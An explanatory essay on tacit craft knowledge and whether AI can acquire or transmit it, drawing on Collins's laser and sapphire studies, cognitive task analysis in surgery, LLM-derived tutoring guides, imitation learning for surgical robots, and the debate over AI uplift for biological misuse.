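# Can AI systems acquire tacit craft knowledge, and what safety problems follow?

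## What tacit knowledge is, and why its absence might limit AI

Tacit knowledge is know-how that a skilled person uses but has not put, or cannot put, fully into words. Riding a bicycle is the usual example. A parent can tell a child to sit up, look ahead and keep pedalling, but the child will still fall over, because the advice leaves out what keeps the parent upright. Most cyclists ride well with little idea of how they balance, and some have the wrong idea. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is set down in words, figures, drawings or code that another person can use, such as a timetable or a wiring diagram.

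Surgeons, machinists and laboratory scientists all rely on tacit knowledge. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, is trained mainly on text, so it may never have had the chance to learn what skilled people didn't write down. If so, that limits what AI can do for the skilled trades. It may also limit the harm AI can do, since some of the most dangerous projects a person might attempt with its help, such as making a biological weapon, involve laboratory work. How far this argument holds depends on what tacit knowledge is, and philosophers and sociologists have used the term in several ways.

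### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945), Gilbert Ryle imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and still plays badly, because he also has to notice when a maxim fits the position and see how to apply it. If that only required knowing further truths, he would need to know how to apply those too, and so on for ever. Ryle concluded that know-how, which people show by doing things, is different from knowledge of facts and cannot be built up from it.

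Philosophers still disagree about whether know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* recounts, Stanley and Williamson revived the view that it is. Critics object that someone can know a fact about how to swim and still be unable to swim. For example, an instructor might point to a swimmer and truthfully tell a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. Defenders of the factual view mostly grant the example and reply that the pupil has to grasp the fact in a "practical" way. The philosopher Pavese compares this practical grasp to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the machine can already execute. On her account, instructions give a reader the skill only if the reader can already perform every step, which would explain why the same page can be enough for an expert but useless to a beginner.

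Ryle allowed that one can always, at least in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, so he did not think skill was impossible to put into words. He held that even a complete written account of a craft might not make its reader a craftsman.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, attributed this to attention. A skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its parts without focusing on them. A batsman watches the ball, for example, and misses the stroke if he looks at his bat. To describe the parts, he would have to attend to them, and then they would stop working together. Recognition works the same way. People identify a familiar face at a glance but cannot list the features they go by. The British police at the time had a file of 550 facial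 features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result served only as one clue among others. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from textbooks, but Polanyi thought this knowledge useless until they had learned to apply it at the bedside.

Polanyi anticipated the objections that researchers can film a skilled movement and identify its elements, and that teachers can pass skills on. He accepted both facts, but replied that the cyclist could ride before anyone analysed the film, and that a learner who has mastered each element still has to find the knack of combining them. Teaching works, he argued, because the pupil makes an intelligent effort and discovers something the teacher could not say.

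All of this concerns what people can put into words, but a machine may not need to be told. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer towards the side on which you are falling, along a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is your speed and *α* is the angle of imbalance. Nobody can ride by working this out as they go, but the sociologist Harry Collins has remarked, in a passage quoted in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, that a robot with much faster reactions might. Machines don't always need a formula, either. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) contrasts the AI of the 1980s, when programmers interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, with neural networks, which adjust themselves to examples. Such a network can reportedly sort badly handwritten numerals into the right ten classes without anyone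 giving it rules for telling them apart.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins came to the subject through fieldwork on how physicists learned to build a new type of laser. He thinks people have used "tacit knowledge" as a single name for three things, all of which can be found in a bakery. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he admits that his own earlier writings did not distinguish them.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that someone else needs to hear it. For example, a baker might give a friend her recipe but forget to mention that her oven runs hot. Some authors call this kind "weak", and Collins agrees that it is tacit "for no deep reason".

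Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the trained body and senses, such as touch, timing and the ability to judge by eye. A baker knows when to stop kneading from how the dough pushes against her palms, while someone who has only read about kneading will stop too early or too late.

Collective tacit knowledge, which other writers call "communal", is know-how that a team or community holds and that newcomers learn by taking part. Collins analysed the work of a master baker and found that machines could take over much of it, but not the judgement of how lopsided a loaf can be and still go on sale, because that standard is collective. The unwritten rules of conversation are another example. People learn how long a pause has to be to feel awkward by growing up among other speakers.

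These kinds of tacit knowledge lead to different predictions about AI. If the missing knowledge is relational, someone who asks the right questions can get the expert to explain it, at least a bit at a time, and once it is written down a language model can learn it like anything else. But as Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, people working at the edge of a field keep inventing new techniques, which spread by talk and reach print later, if at all. A model trained on text should therefore be weakest on new techniques and much better on old, settled ones.

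If the missing knowledge is somatic, more sentences may not help much, but engineers can record the movements and forces of a skilled hand, or build a machine that does the job another way, as an automatic typing machine does without fingers. Collective knowledge is the hardest to separate from the people who have it, because the community keeps revising its standards and an outsider has to keep taking part to keep up. Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit and that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee", though he says this is not a prophecy.

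Collins stresses that these kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel alike to the learner. A beginner whose bread seems wrong cannot tell whether the recipe left something out, his hands are clumsy, or the loaf is in fact fine by local standards. Anyone studying him has the same problem, because a failure to follow written instructions shows that some knowledge was missing but not which kind.

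*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins confuses a task with a person's knowledge of it. A skilled typist knows where the keys are without thinking, and her knowledge stays tacit even if an engineer builds a typing machine. This seems right as a point about the word "knowledge". It also shows that talk of AI "acquiring" a craft is ambiguous, because a machine can do the typist's job without capturing what she knows, let alone making it available to anyone else.

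### Three questions about AI and skill

It helps to ask separately whether an AI system can state the know-how, whether a machine can perform the skill, and whether an AI system can help a person acquire it. Polanyi could state a formula for balancing a bicycle, but learning the formula doesn't teach anyone to ride. A robot that rode by the formula wouldn't help a child learn either. A parent who runs alongside holding the saddle can help the child learn, despite being able to explain very little. A model's high score on a written test and a robot's success at a task are therefore both weak evidence that a beginner could learn the skill from either system.

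Writers on AI safety usually discuss help to people under the name of uplift: how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet. The comparison is essential, because a person who succeeds with a chatbot might have done just as well with a search engine and some videos. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, use "human uplift studies" for research that measures the effect of AI access on human performance. Others use the word differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets several definitions side by side:

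- A paper from the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI.
- The UK government's AI institute has used "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors might use AI to carry out harmful tasks in the real world.
- The developer Anthropic has a similar focus, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without a definition of how to measure the effect.
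- OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the change in performance from one version of a model to the next, a quantity with no human in it.

Two documents that both report "uplift" may therefore be reporting different things. The word also suggests an improvement, but a study can find that access to AI made no difference or made people perform worse.

Uplift, as defined here, concerns performance, which can improve without any learning. Someone might finish a job by following a chatbot's instructions line by line and be unable to repeat it the next day without them. A teacher would count that as a failure, but it would not reassure someone worried about misuse, who cares whether the job got done.

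### The argument from missing skill

Misuse is where the puzzle about unwritten know-how has had most influence on policy. When people ask whether AI could help someone without training to make a biological weapon, a common answer is that the work takes practical skill and that a chatbot cannot pass it on. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Certain dangerous work needs tacit skill.
2. That skill is largely missing from the data on which AI systems train.
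3. An AI system cannot supply what its data lack.
4. So the missing data are a barrier to the dangerous use of AI.

Support for premise 1 comes largely from the social study of science. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, describe skills that scientists gain through experience, teamwork and professional networks, and cannot readily get from journal articles. They regard these skills as crucial to success in science, and cite research on past state weapons programmes to similar effect. In their view, policy discussions had focused on access to materials and publications and had mostly ignored the people who would have to do the work.

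They also quote an opposing view, that synthetic biology, the attempt to make living things easier to engineer, aims to do away with the need for tacit knowledge. More recently, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, an October 2026 article by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, defines tacit knowledge much as others do but objects that the term lumps together skills that beginners pick up quickly and judgement that takes years to develop. The article argues that this makes a mixed set of obstacles look like a single large one. Its distinction differs from Collins's classification, which sorts knowledge by what stops people from writing it down rather than by how long it takes to learn. A skill can be impossible to describe and still easy to pick up, as cycling is for most children.

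Collins and Thorne support premise 2 with an example from physics. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no, because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style reminded them of a familiar sort of crank. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models have little access to that talk. This argument is about collective knowledge, and it doesn't show how much relational or somatic knowledge is missing from the data. Collins and Thorne also expect models to become able to learn from speech, but they think haphazard listening would be a poor substitute for the structured exposure of an apprenticeship.

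Collins's other work is in some tension with premise 3. He and his colleagues have long argued that a person immersed in a community's language, without doing its practical work, can learn to talk so fluently that conversational tests do not distinguish them from a full member. If language carries that much of a practice, a system trained on enough of it might supply more than the gaps in its data suggest. Premise 3 also means something different for each of the three questions. It seems most plausible when the question is whether AI can state know-how, because a model has no obvious way to report a fact that no one recorded and that it cannot work out from what they did record. It is less obvious when the question is whether AI can help a person learn, because on Polanyi's account even a human teacher can only encourage and correct pupils while they find the knack themselves.

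Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, criticize this conclusion, contending that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. The conclusion also covers only what an AI system can contribute. Missing data would restrict that contribution only until someone collected them, and would not stop a person from learning by practice or from a colleague.

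No single kind of evidence covers all of these steps. Fieldwork among experts shows how much know-how goes unsaid, and what kind, so it bears on premise 2 and, where the work is dangerous, on premise 1. Histories of weapons programmes bear on premise 1 more directly, but there are few of them, and the effects of skill are hard to separate from those of management and the division of labour. Recording skilled work and training machines on the recordings shows how much of the gap in premise 2 people could fill, and whether a machine can then perform the task.

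Written tests provide limited evidence on premise 3, because they can only cover knowledge that someone has put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test whose "tacit knowledge" questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field. Finding the answers would require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing the right people. This is relational knowledge, already made explicit in the answer options. Controlled trials test more directly whether a model helps people. Researchers randomly give some participants access to an AI system and compare how everyone performs. The result holds for the people, tasks and model versions in the trial. The two methods can give different results, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports one such trial, warns against using scores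 on expert-written questions to predict how useful a model will be to novices.

Experts can judge the conclusion directly, through forecasts or otherwise, but they have the same incomplete evidence as everyone else. Observing people using AI systems at work shows what they ask for and whether they can act on the answers, which is evidence about premise 3 outside the laboratory. Without a comparison group, it cannot show how they would have managed without AI.

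## What experts leave out when they explain their work

### Copying a laser

The TEA laser, which fires pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide gas at atmospheric pressure, drew Collins to the study of tacit knowledge. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the skill reached Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their staff at length and looked over their equipment, and later visited the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. The case suited him partly because he could easily recognise success by whether the laser fired.

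Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser, and one visit was often not enough. The explainer's own experience also mattered. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

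Scientists left out some of the missing information on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always gives enough to prove you have done something, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British university groups saw one another as competitors, and some answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. One scientist said he told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

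Secrecy cannot explain every omission, though, because the laboratories with working lasers did not fully know which features mattered. One of them passed on a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found the job impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

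Collins gives a clearer example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The laser would fire only if the lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode was short, because a long lead has too much inductance (it resists sudden changes in current). People who had visited a working laboratory copied the complicated metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode. A circuit diagram doesn't show how far apart the parts should be, so people who had only the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lead was too long.

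This looks like relational tacit knowledge, since physicists could explain the inductance problem in a sentence once they understood it. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, reads him as classing this sort of craft knowledge as collective. Such knowledge may not spread between laboratories unless they exchange staff. That classification has some merit, since visitors picked up the habits of a small community whether or not anyone understood the reasons for them. But keeping the lead short did not require a community, and a better article would have helped the people who failed.

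Collins was cautious about generalizing from the laser case. He thought a new experimental field was an unusually good place to find tacit knowledge, and he did not rule out that somebody could build the laser from published accounts or reinvent it. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version.

### Measuring sapphire

Twenty-five years later Collins found a case in which even visits failed at first. Physicists designing gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material with a high quality factor, or Q, which means that its vibrations die away slowly. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) recounts that a team at Moscow State University had for about twenty years reported Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷ until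 the summer of 1999.

To measure Q, physicists hang a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, make it vibrate and time how long the vibration takes to fade. Any energy that leaks into the thread makes the crystal look worse than it is, so most of the skill is in hanging it.

A group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group spent three weeks trying twenty suspension arrangements on it without success. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and replied that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They kept trying anyway, because they had watched him work and trusted him. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999, and after another week he and the group measured a Q above 10⁸.

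The fine silk thread needed a little grease, which Checkhov supplied by running the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had the right kind of skin, so their notebooks record changes from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

The Russian team did, however, partly describe the trick in a book, available in English since 1985. They wrote that a fatty film between thread and crystal is important and suggested pork fat, but they could not specify how much because there is no vocabulary for such amounts. Collins watched one run that gave a slightly low reading, and a Glasgow physicist attributed this to the band of grease, which looked a bit thin to him. He said he could "sort of tell" from experience.

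That judgement is somatic tacit knowledge because it depends on a practised eye. The group also learned relational tacit knowledge from Checkhov, which he could have explained in an email if anybody had known to ask. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did, and he made his trial runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the pumping time.

The Glasgow group also learned what they called patience. They had been inclined to believe a result if several runs in a morning gave the same Q, whereas Checkhov would go on for days making tiny changes. Collins thought that scientific papers could convey some of this by reporting how many months and runs a result had taken, so that readers would at least know how long to persist before giving up.

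A group could also reproduce the Russian results without a visit from Checkhov. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported doing so independently, using tungsten wire instead of silk.

### How cognitive task analysis works

The physicists learned by watching and working together. Psychologists and educators have tried to get at the same sort of knowledge through cognitive task analysis, a kind of structured interviewing that aims to draw out the steps and decisions an expert makes without noticing. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) explain in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* why experts might need this help. As a skill becomes automatic with years of practice, its steps blend together and the expert loses conscious access to them.

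Versions of the method differ in detail. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, applied it to cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck:

1. They interviewed six trauma surgeons separately. Each surgeon described the goal of the operation, the equipment, when to operate and when not to, every action, every decision with the conditions for choosing each option, and the standard for success.
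2. They turned each transcript into a written procedure and sent it back to that surgeon for correction.
3. They merged the corrected versions into a single "gold standard" document, which all six surgeons reviewed again.
4. They picked out the critical decisions and combined them with the actions to make a checklist, which the surgeons also checked.
5. From the checklist they wrote a lecture, a script for the instructor and an aid for students to use while practising.

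Many analysts use prompts to jog the expert's memory. In *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development*, a doctor is filmed inserting a catheter into a mannequin while explaining the procedure as if to a first-year trainee. He then lists any steps he may have missed, and finally reviews the video with an interviewer. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* has interviewers ask surgeons about errors they have made or seen, and about examples of poor performance. These questions may bring out warnings that surgeons don't think to give when an operation goes smoothly.

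Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of expertise takes 30 to 35 hours of work. They settled for three surgeons because research in other fields suggested that two to five experts were enough. The joint framework typically calls for more than fifteen experts and allows three to six months.

### What surgeons leave out

Sullivan and colleagues filmed three surgeons with reputations as outstanding teachers while each taught a colonoscopy to a junior trainee. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. They then interviewed the surgeons and used the interviews to compile a list of 26 essential steps and a list of decisions (the paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others). While teaching, the surgeons had mentioned 61%, 46% and 50% of the steps. When the researchers counted only the steps that each surgeon had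 explained how to do, the shares fell to 50%, 30% and 26%. The surgeons had described 43%, 25% and 38% of the decisions.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports similar figures for cricothyrotomy. Three experts who taught the operation on video left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time.

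In this study, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items on a master list before any prompting, and 31 with prompting. Good interviewing helped a great deal, but the average expert still left out about a third of the list.

Interviewing several people fills some of the remaining gaps, because experts omit different things. Yeung, McMillan and colleagues asked three surgeons about basic surgical skills. On average, each surgeon omitted 27% to 40% of the steps, depending on the skill, and only 30% to 48% of the steps appeared in all three surgeons' accounts.

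Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, compared ways of getting experts to describe a procedure. Ten trauma surgeons explained how to insert an emergency shunt into the femoral artery, in the thigh. Four spoke from memory, five had visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them, and one went through a structured interview called cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who spoke from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions, and the structured interview produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. But only one surgeon was interviewed this way, and that surgeon, whom the researchers chose at random, may simply have been good at explaining.

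Experts sometimes leave out steps that they could easily put into words. The colonoscopy list includes getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, which any surgeon could mention if he thought the trainee needed to hear it. Sullivan and colleagues tried to allow for this by letting each surgeon add whatever he had missed after the procedure was over.

A deeper limit of the percentages is that the researchers drew up their lists from interviews, so every item is something an expert eventually said. In the colonoscopy study, they interviewed the same three surgeons whose teaching they were scoring. The studies are good evidence that surgeons have a lot of relational knowledge they don't pass on unprompted, but they can't show how much know-how stayed unsaid even in the interviews.

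### Whether the missing steps help trainees

Campbell and colleagues then tested their teaching materials by randomly assigning 26 medical students and junior surgeons to either a course based on the interviews or the usual course. Five surgeons who did not know who had taken which course watched them operate on a model. Those who took the interview-based course scored an average of 17.75 out of 19, compared with 15.14 for those who took the usual course. The groups did not differ significantly on a written test of knowledge.

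The result is encouraging, but the two courses differed in more than their content. One of the interviewed surgeons taught the first group, while the second group's instructor had seen none of the material. The scoring checklist also came from the interviews, so the first group had in effect practised with an aid based on the marking scheme.

Sullivan and colleagues knew of two earlier randomised trials in surgery, both with favourable results. In one, 26 new surgical interns learned to insert a catheter into a large central vein. Twelve took a three-hour course based on cognitive task analysis, most of it hands-on practice with models, and the other fourteen learned from more senior trainees in the usual way. Over the next two and a half months, all 26 performed the procedure on critically ill patients. Those who took the course scored 12.6 out of 14 on a checklist, against 7.5 for the rest,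 and needed about half as many attempts to find the vein (3.3 against 6.4).

Results on real patients are stronger evidence than results on a model. But the other interns had no course, so practice alone might explain the difference, regardless of where the course content came from.

Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, similarly object that in earlier trials in general, the design of the teaching changed along with the source of its content. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, puts the average gain in learning at 45% over existing methods of task analysis. Some of that gain may come from better lessons rather than from details experts had left out.

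### The bottleneck in expert systems

Programmers ran into the same problem when they built expert systems, the rule-based programs of the 1970s and 1980s. The computer could apply the rules quickly, but getting them from experts was slow, and researchers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

A well-known case is R1, a program that John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation at the end of the 1970s to work out how the parts in a customer's computer order should fit together. McDermott's first round of interviews and reading gave him about 250 rules, which were enough for simple orders. The company's engineers knew more than this, but it came to mind only when they saw the program make mistakes. They could then say what the program should have done, and within months it had about 750 rules.

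*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) describes two lasting problems with elicitation, the process of drawing out an expert's knowledge. Elicitation depends on what experts can put into words, and somebody then has to analyse and organise what they say. Cho and colleagues gave an LLM a record of experts at work and asked it to explain how the experts make their decisions.

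### When a model explains the expert

They studied maths tutoring by text, using an existing collection of 700 exchanges between tutors and children in the first to fifth grades. Each exchange ends with a mistake by the child, and the collection includes a novice tutor's reply to it and the reply an expert would have given. Its creators had also carried out a cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors and condensed the results into a three-step guide: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind that strategy.

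Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to describe how expert maths teachers think. In one condition, it had no examples. In another, it had 320 of the exchanges and could answer in any format. In a third, it had the same exchanges but had to produce exactly three steps. The researchers compared the resulting guides with the guide from the interviews and with having no guide.

In the first study, GPT-4o used each guide to write replies to 122 mistakes it had not seen. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human they seemed. Every guide raised the average score compared with using no guide. The interview guide raised it by 0.47 points, and the free-form guide based on the exchanges raised it by 0.72. Requiring the model to answer in three steps lowered the scores slightly.

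In the second study, 456 people (after exclusions) with no experience of maths tutoring read one of the guides, or none, and each wrote replies to five mistakes. This time the scores covered only usefulness and caring. People without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts on average, and people with the interview guide scored 0.43 below. People with the free-form guide from the exchanges scored about the same as the experts, and their lead of about half a point over the interview-guide group was statistically significant.

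Cho and colleagues conclude that the model recovered tacit knowledge the experts could not articulate, but their breakdown of the scores supports a narrower claim. Most of the advantage over the interview guide was in scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not significant in either study. The model's guide has tutors begin by acknowledging the child's effort and end with encouragement. The interview guide includes encouragement too, but only as one entry in long lists of possible strategies and intentions. Expert tutors surely know that they encourage children, so the model may have improved the layout of the advice more than its depth.

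Another of their checks supports the same conclusion. They replaced the model's guide with general tips from two university and college teaching websites, and the overall scores did not differ significantly. But the guide from the exchanges scored 0.4 and 0.6 points higher on usefulness, which suggests that the model had picked up something specific to maths.

GPT-4o may be biased when it scores its own work. Eight people with tutoring experience scored a sample of the replies, and their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71), though less well on usefulness (0.54). The main results of the first study held up when a model from another company did the scoring, and when two newer models from a third company carried out every step. With a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the results were no better than with no guide. No children took part in the new studies, so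 the scores measure how good a reply looked, not whether a child learned from it.

### What might carry over to manual work

Tutoring by text is an easy case because it is a verbal skill. The transcript contains everything the expert did that could have affected the child, and a novice can act on the guide immediately because anyone who can type can write phrases like "Good try".

Speech is only a small part of what a surgeon does during an operation, so a model would also need some record of her hands and instruments. The model would then have to put its conclusions into words, and Pavese's account of skill suggests that written steps help only a reader who can already perform each of them. Cho and colleagues recommend further tests in sales, negotiation and creative work, but make no claim about manual skills.

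The general idea could still apply in part. Surgeons' decisions are a promising case, because they are what surgeons most often leave out, and a trainee can follow many of them once someone has spelled them out. Looking at behaviour also has an advantage over interviewing when the experts don't know what matters. Someone who compared enough working and failed TEA lasers might have noticed the short lead, even if no builder had mentioned it.

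### What interviews cannot reach

An interviewer is unlikely to ask about the length of a lead if neither they nor the expert suspects that it matters. The laser builders learned which features mattered by trial and error, and by seeing that banister rail worked well enough for other people. Better questions would not have saved them all of that work.

Interviews can capture some of what a team knows. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers showed nine experts short videos of coronary bypass operations and drew out 137 items, including 33 decisions and 23 critical communications within the team. A newcomer can learn from such a list what team members need to say to one another, but is less likely to learn the shared sense of timing and tone that they develop by working together. The list will also become outdated as the team changes its habits.

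Cognitive task analysis relies on what experts say, which matters most for skills of the hands and senses. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, counts 73 uses of interviews and 27 of observation as data sources. Some interviewers ask about touch. In *Understanding the Cognitive Demands, Skills, and Assessment Approaches for Endotracheal Intubation*, a sample question asks what an expert sees or feels when the blade that guides a breathing tube is in the right place. The answer can tell a trainee what to pay attention to, but she still has to learn to recognise the feeling.

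Sullivan and colleagues compiled a list of the decisions surgeons make during a colonoscopy, including how hard they can push without causing harm. The surgeons said in interviews that they make this judgement, and the list reminds trainees to make it too, but it does not specify how much force is too much.

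## Learning surgery from recorded operations and teleoperated robots

Surgeons can't say exactly how hard they can safely push, but a machine might learn this from recordings of them at work. Surgery is a natural place to try, because it is probably the best-recorded manual craft.

### What operating theatres record

In keyhole surgery, the surgeon works through small cuts with long, thin instruments and watches a screen showing video from an endoscope, a slim camera inside the body. A recording of that video shows much the same view the surgeon had, whereas a film of a baker shows the baker from the outside.

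Surgical robots can also record the surgeon's movements. A person controls these robots from a distance, which is called teleoperation. With the widely used da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controllers, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient. Every movement passes through a computer, which can store it. Recordings from another robot, the Versius, include the positions of both hand controllers, the surgeon's grip and the scale at which the robot copies her movements, according to *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026).

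Most keyhole surgery leaves no such log. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, cite a figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. But in a sample of US hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, surgeons used hand-held instruments for about three quarters of minimally invasive abdominal operations. These operations leave only video, from which software can estimate the instruments' positions, but usually with errors of several millimetres.

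### How imitation learning works

Imitation learning means training a model to produce the actions a demonstrator took in the same situation. It usually goes like this:

1. A person performs the task many times while a computer records pairs of situations and actions. The situation might be the camera image and the position of the instruments, and the action is what the person did next.
2. Engineers train a policy, a program that takes in a situation and puts out an action, to predict the person's action in each pair.
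3. They run the policy on the robot, where its own actions now affect what it sees next.
4. They find the situations in which it goes wrong, get an expert to show the right action in each, add these to the data and train the policy again.

The method doesn't require anyone to put the skill into words, so it could in principle capture somatic tacit knowledge, though not in a form a trainee could read.

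Most of the difficulty arises in the third step. A policy that drifts a few millimetres from the expert's path receives an image unlike any in its training data. It is then more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

### Why small errors compound

Suppose a task has 100 independent steps, a policy gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the policy could detect and repair nine out of ten of its mistakes, each step would be 99.9% reliable, and the chance of finishing would rise to about 90%.

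Real steps are not independent, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that allows for this. Let *T* be the number of steps and *ε* the chance that the policy departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert meets. If *J* is the expected total cost of a performance, with each step costing at most 1, then:

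*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²*ε*

The square appears because the policy has a chance of roughly *Tε* of going wrong at some point, and may then get everything wrong for up to *T* steps. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, *T*²*ε* is 100, so the bound permits a mistake at every step. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the total error does grow with the square of the task's length.

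Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). Engineers run the current policy and record the situations it reaches. An expert supplies the right action for each one, and the engineers add these examples to the data, retrain the policy and repeat. The extra cost is then about *uTε* plus a constant, where *ε* is now the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can correct an error immediately, *u* is about 1, and the main term in the example falls from 100 mistakes to one.

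When a mistake cannot be undone, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before. This matters in surgery, where a robot can retry a missed grasp of the gallbladder but cannot undo a cut to the bile duct.

### Clipping and cutting at Johns Hopkins

The best-known attempt to train a surgical robot this way is SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Johns Hopkins University, Stanford and the company Optosurgical. The team applied it to part of a gallbladder removal, which they divided into 17 steps. The robot has to grasp the gallbladder, put three clips on each of the two tubes attached to it (a bile duct and an artery) and cut both tubes.

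*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people recorded the training data by operating a da Vinci robot on 34 pig gallbladders outside the body. The data contains about 16,000 short demonstrations, totaling about 17 hours. In *ImitateCholec*, Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since released a slightly larger set of over 18,000 demonstrations, totaling about 20 hours.

SRT-H consists of two models. Every three seconds, the first processes recent endoscope images and outputs an instruction in ordinary English, either the next step or a correction, such as moving the right arm to the right. The second model turns the instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement.

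The team prepared the system for its own mistakes in two ways. According to the *SRT-H* project page, the data collectors deliberately put the robot into failure states, such as missed grasps, and then recorded how to recover. This takes less effort than waiting for the policy to fail, but people have to guess which mistakes the policy will make. The team also used a version of DAgger to refine the model that gives the instructions.

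In the test, SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. People loaded the clips and changed the tools, as a nurse normally would, but did not otherwise intervene. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved less and its movements were smoother, but it was nearly 41% slower.

Completing 17 steps eight times in a row is hard. A policy that got each step right 95% of the time, with no way to recover from errors, would succeed on all eight organs about once in a thousand attempts. But eight organs is too few to establish the reliability a hospital would want. A system that failed on 30% of gallbladders would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding on all eight.

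The organs were also easier to operate on than a live patient because they did not bleed or move with breathing, although the robot still performed well when the team added red dye to imitate blood. Before the training data was recorded, somebody had already dissected each gallbladder until both tubes were clearly visible, a stage that requires much of a surgeon's judgement. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct.

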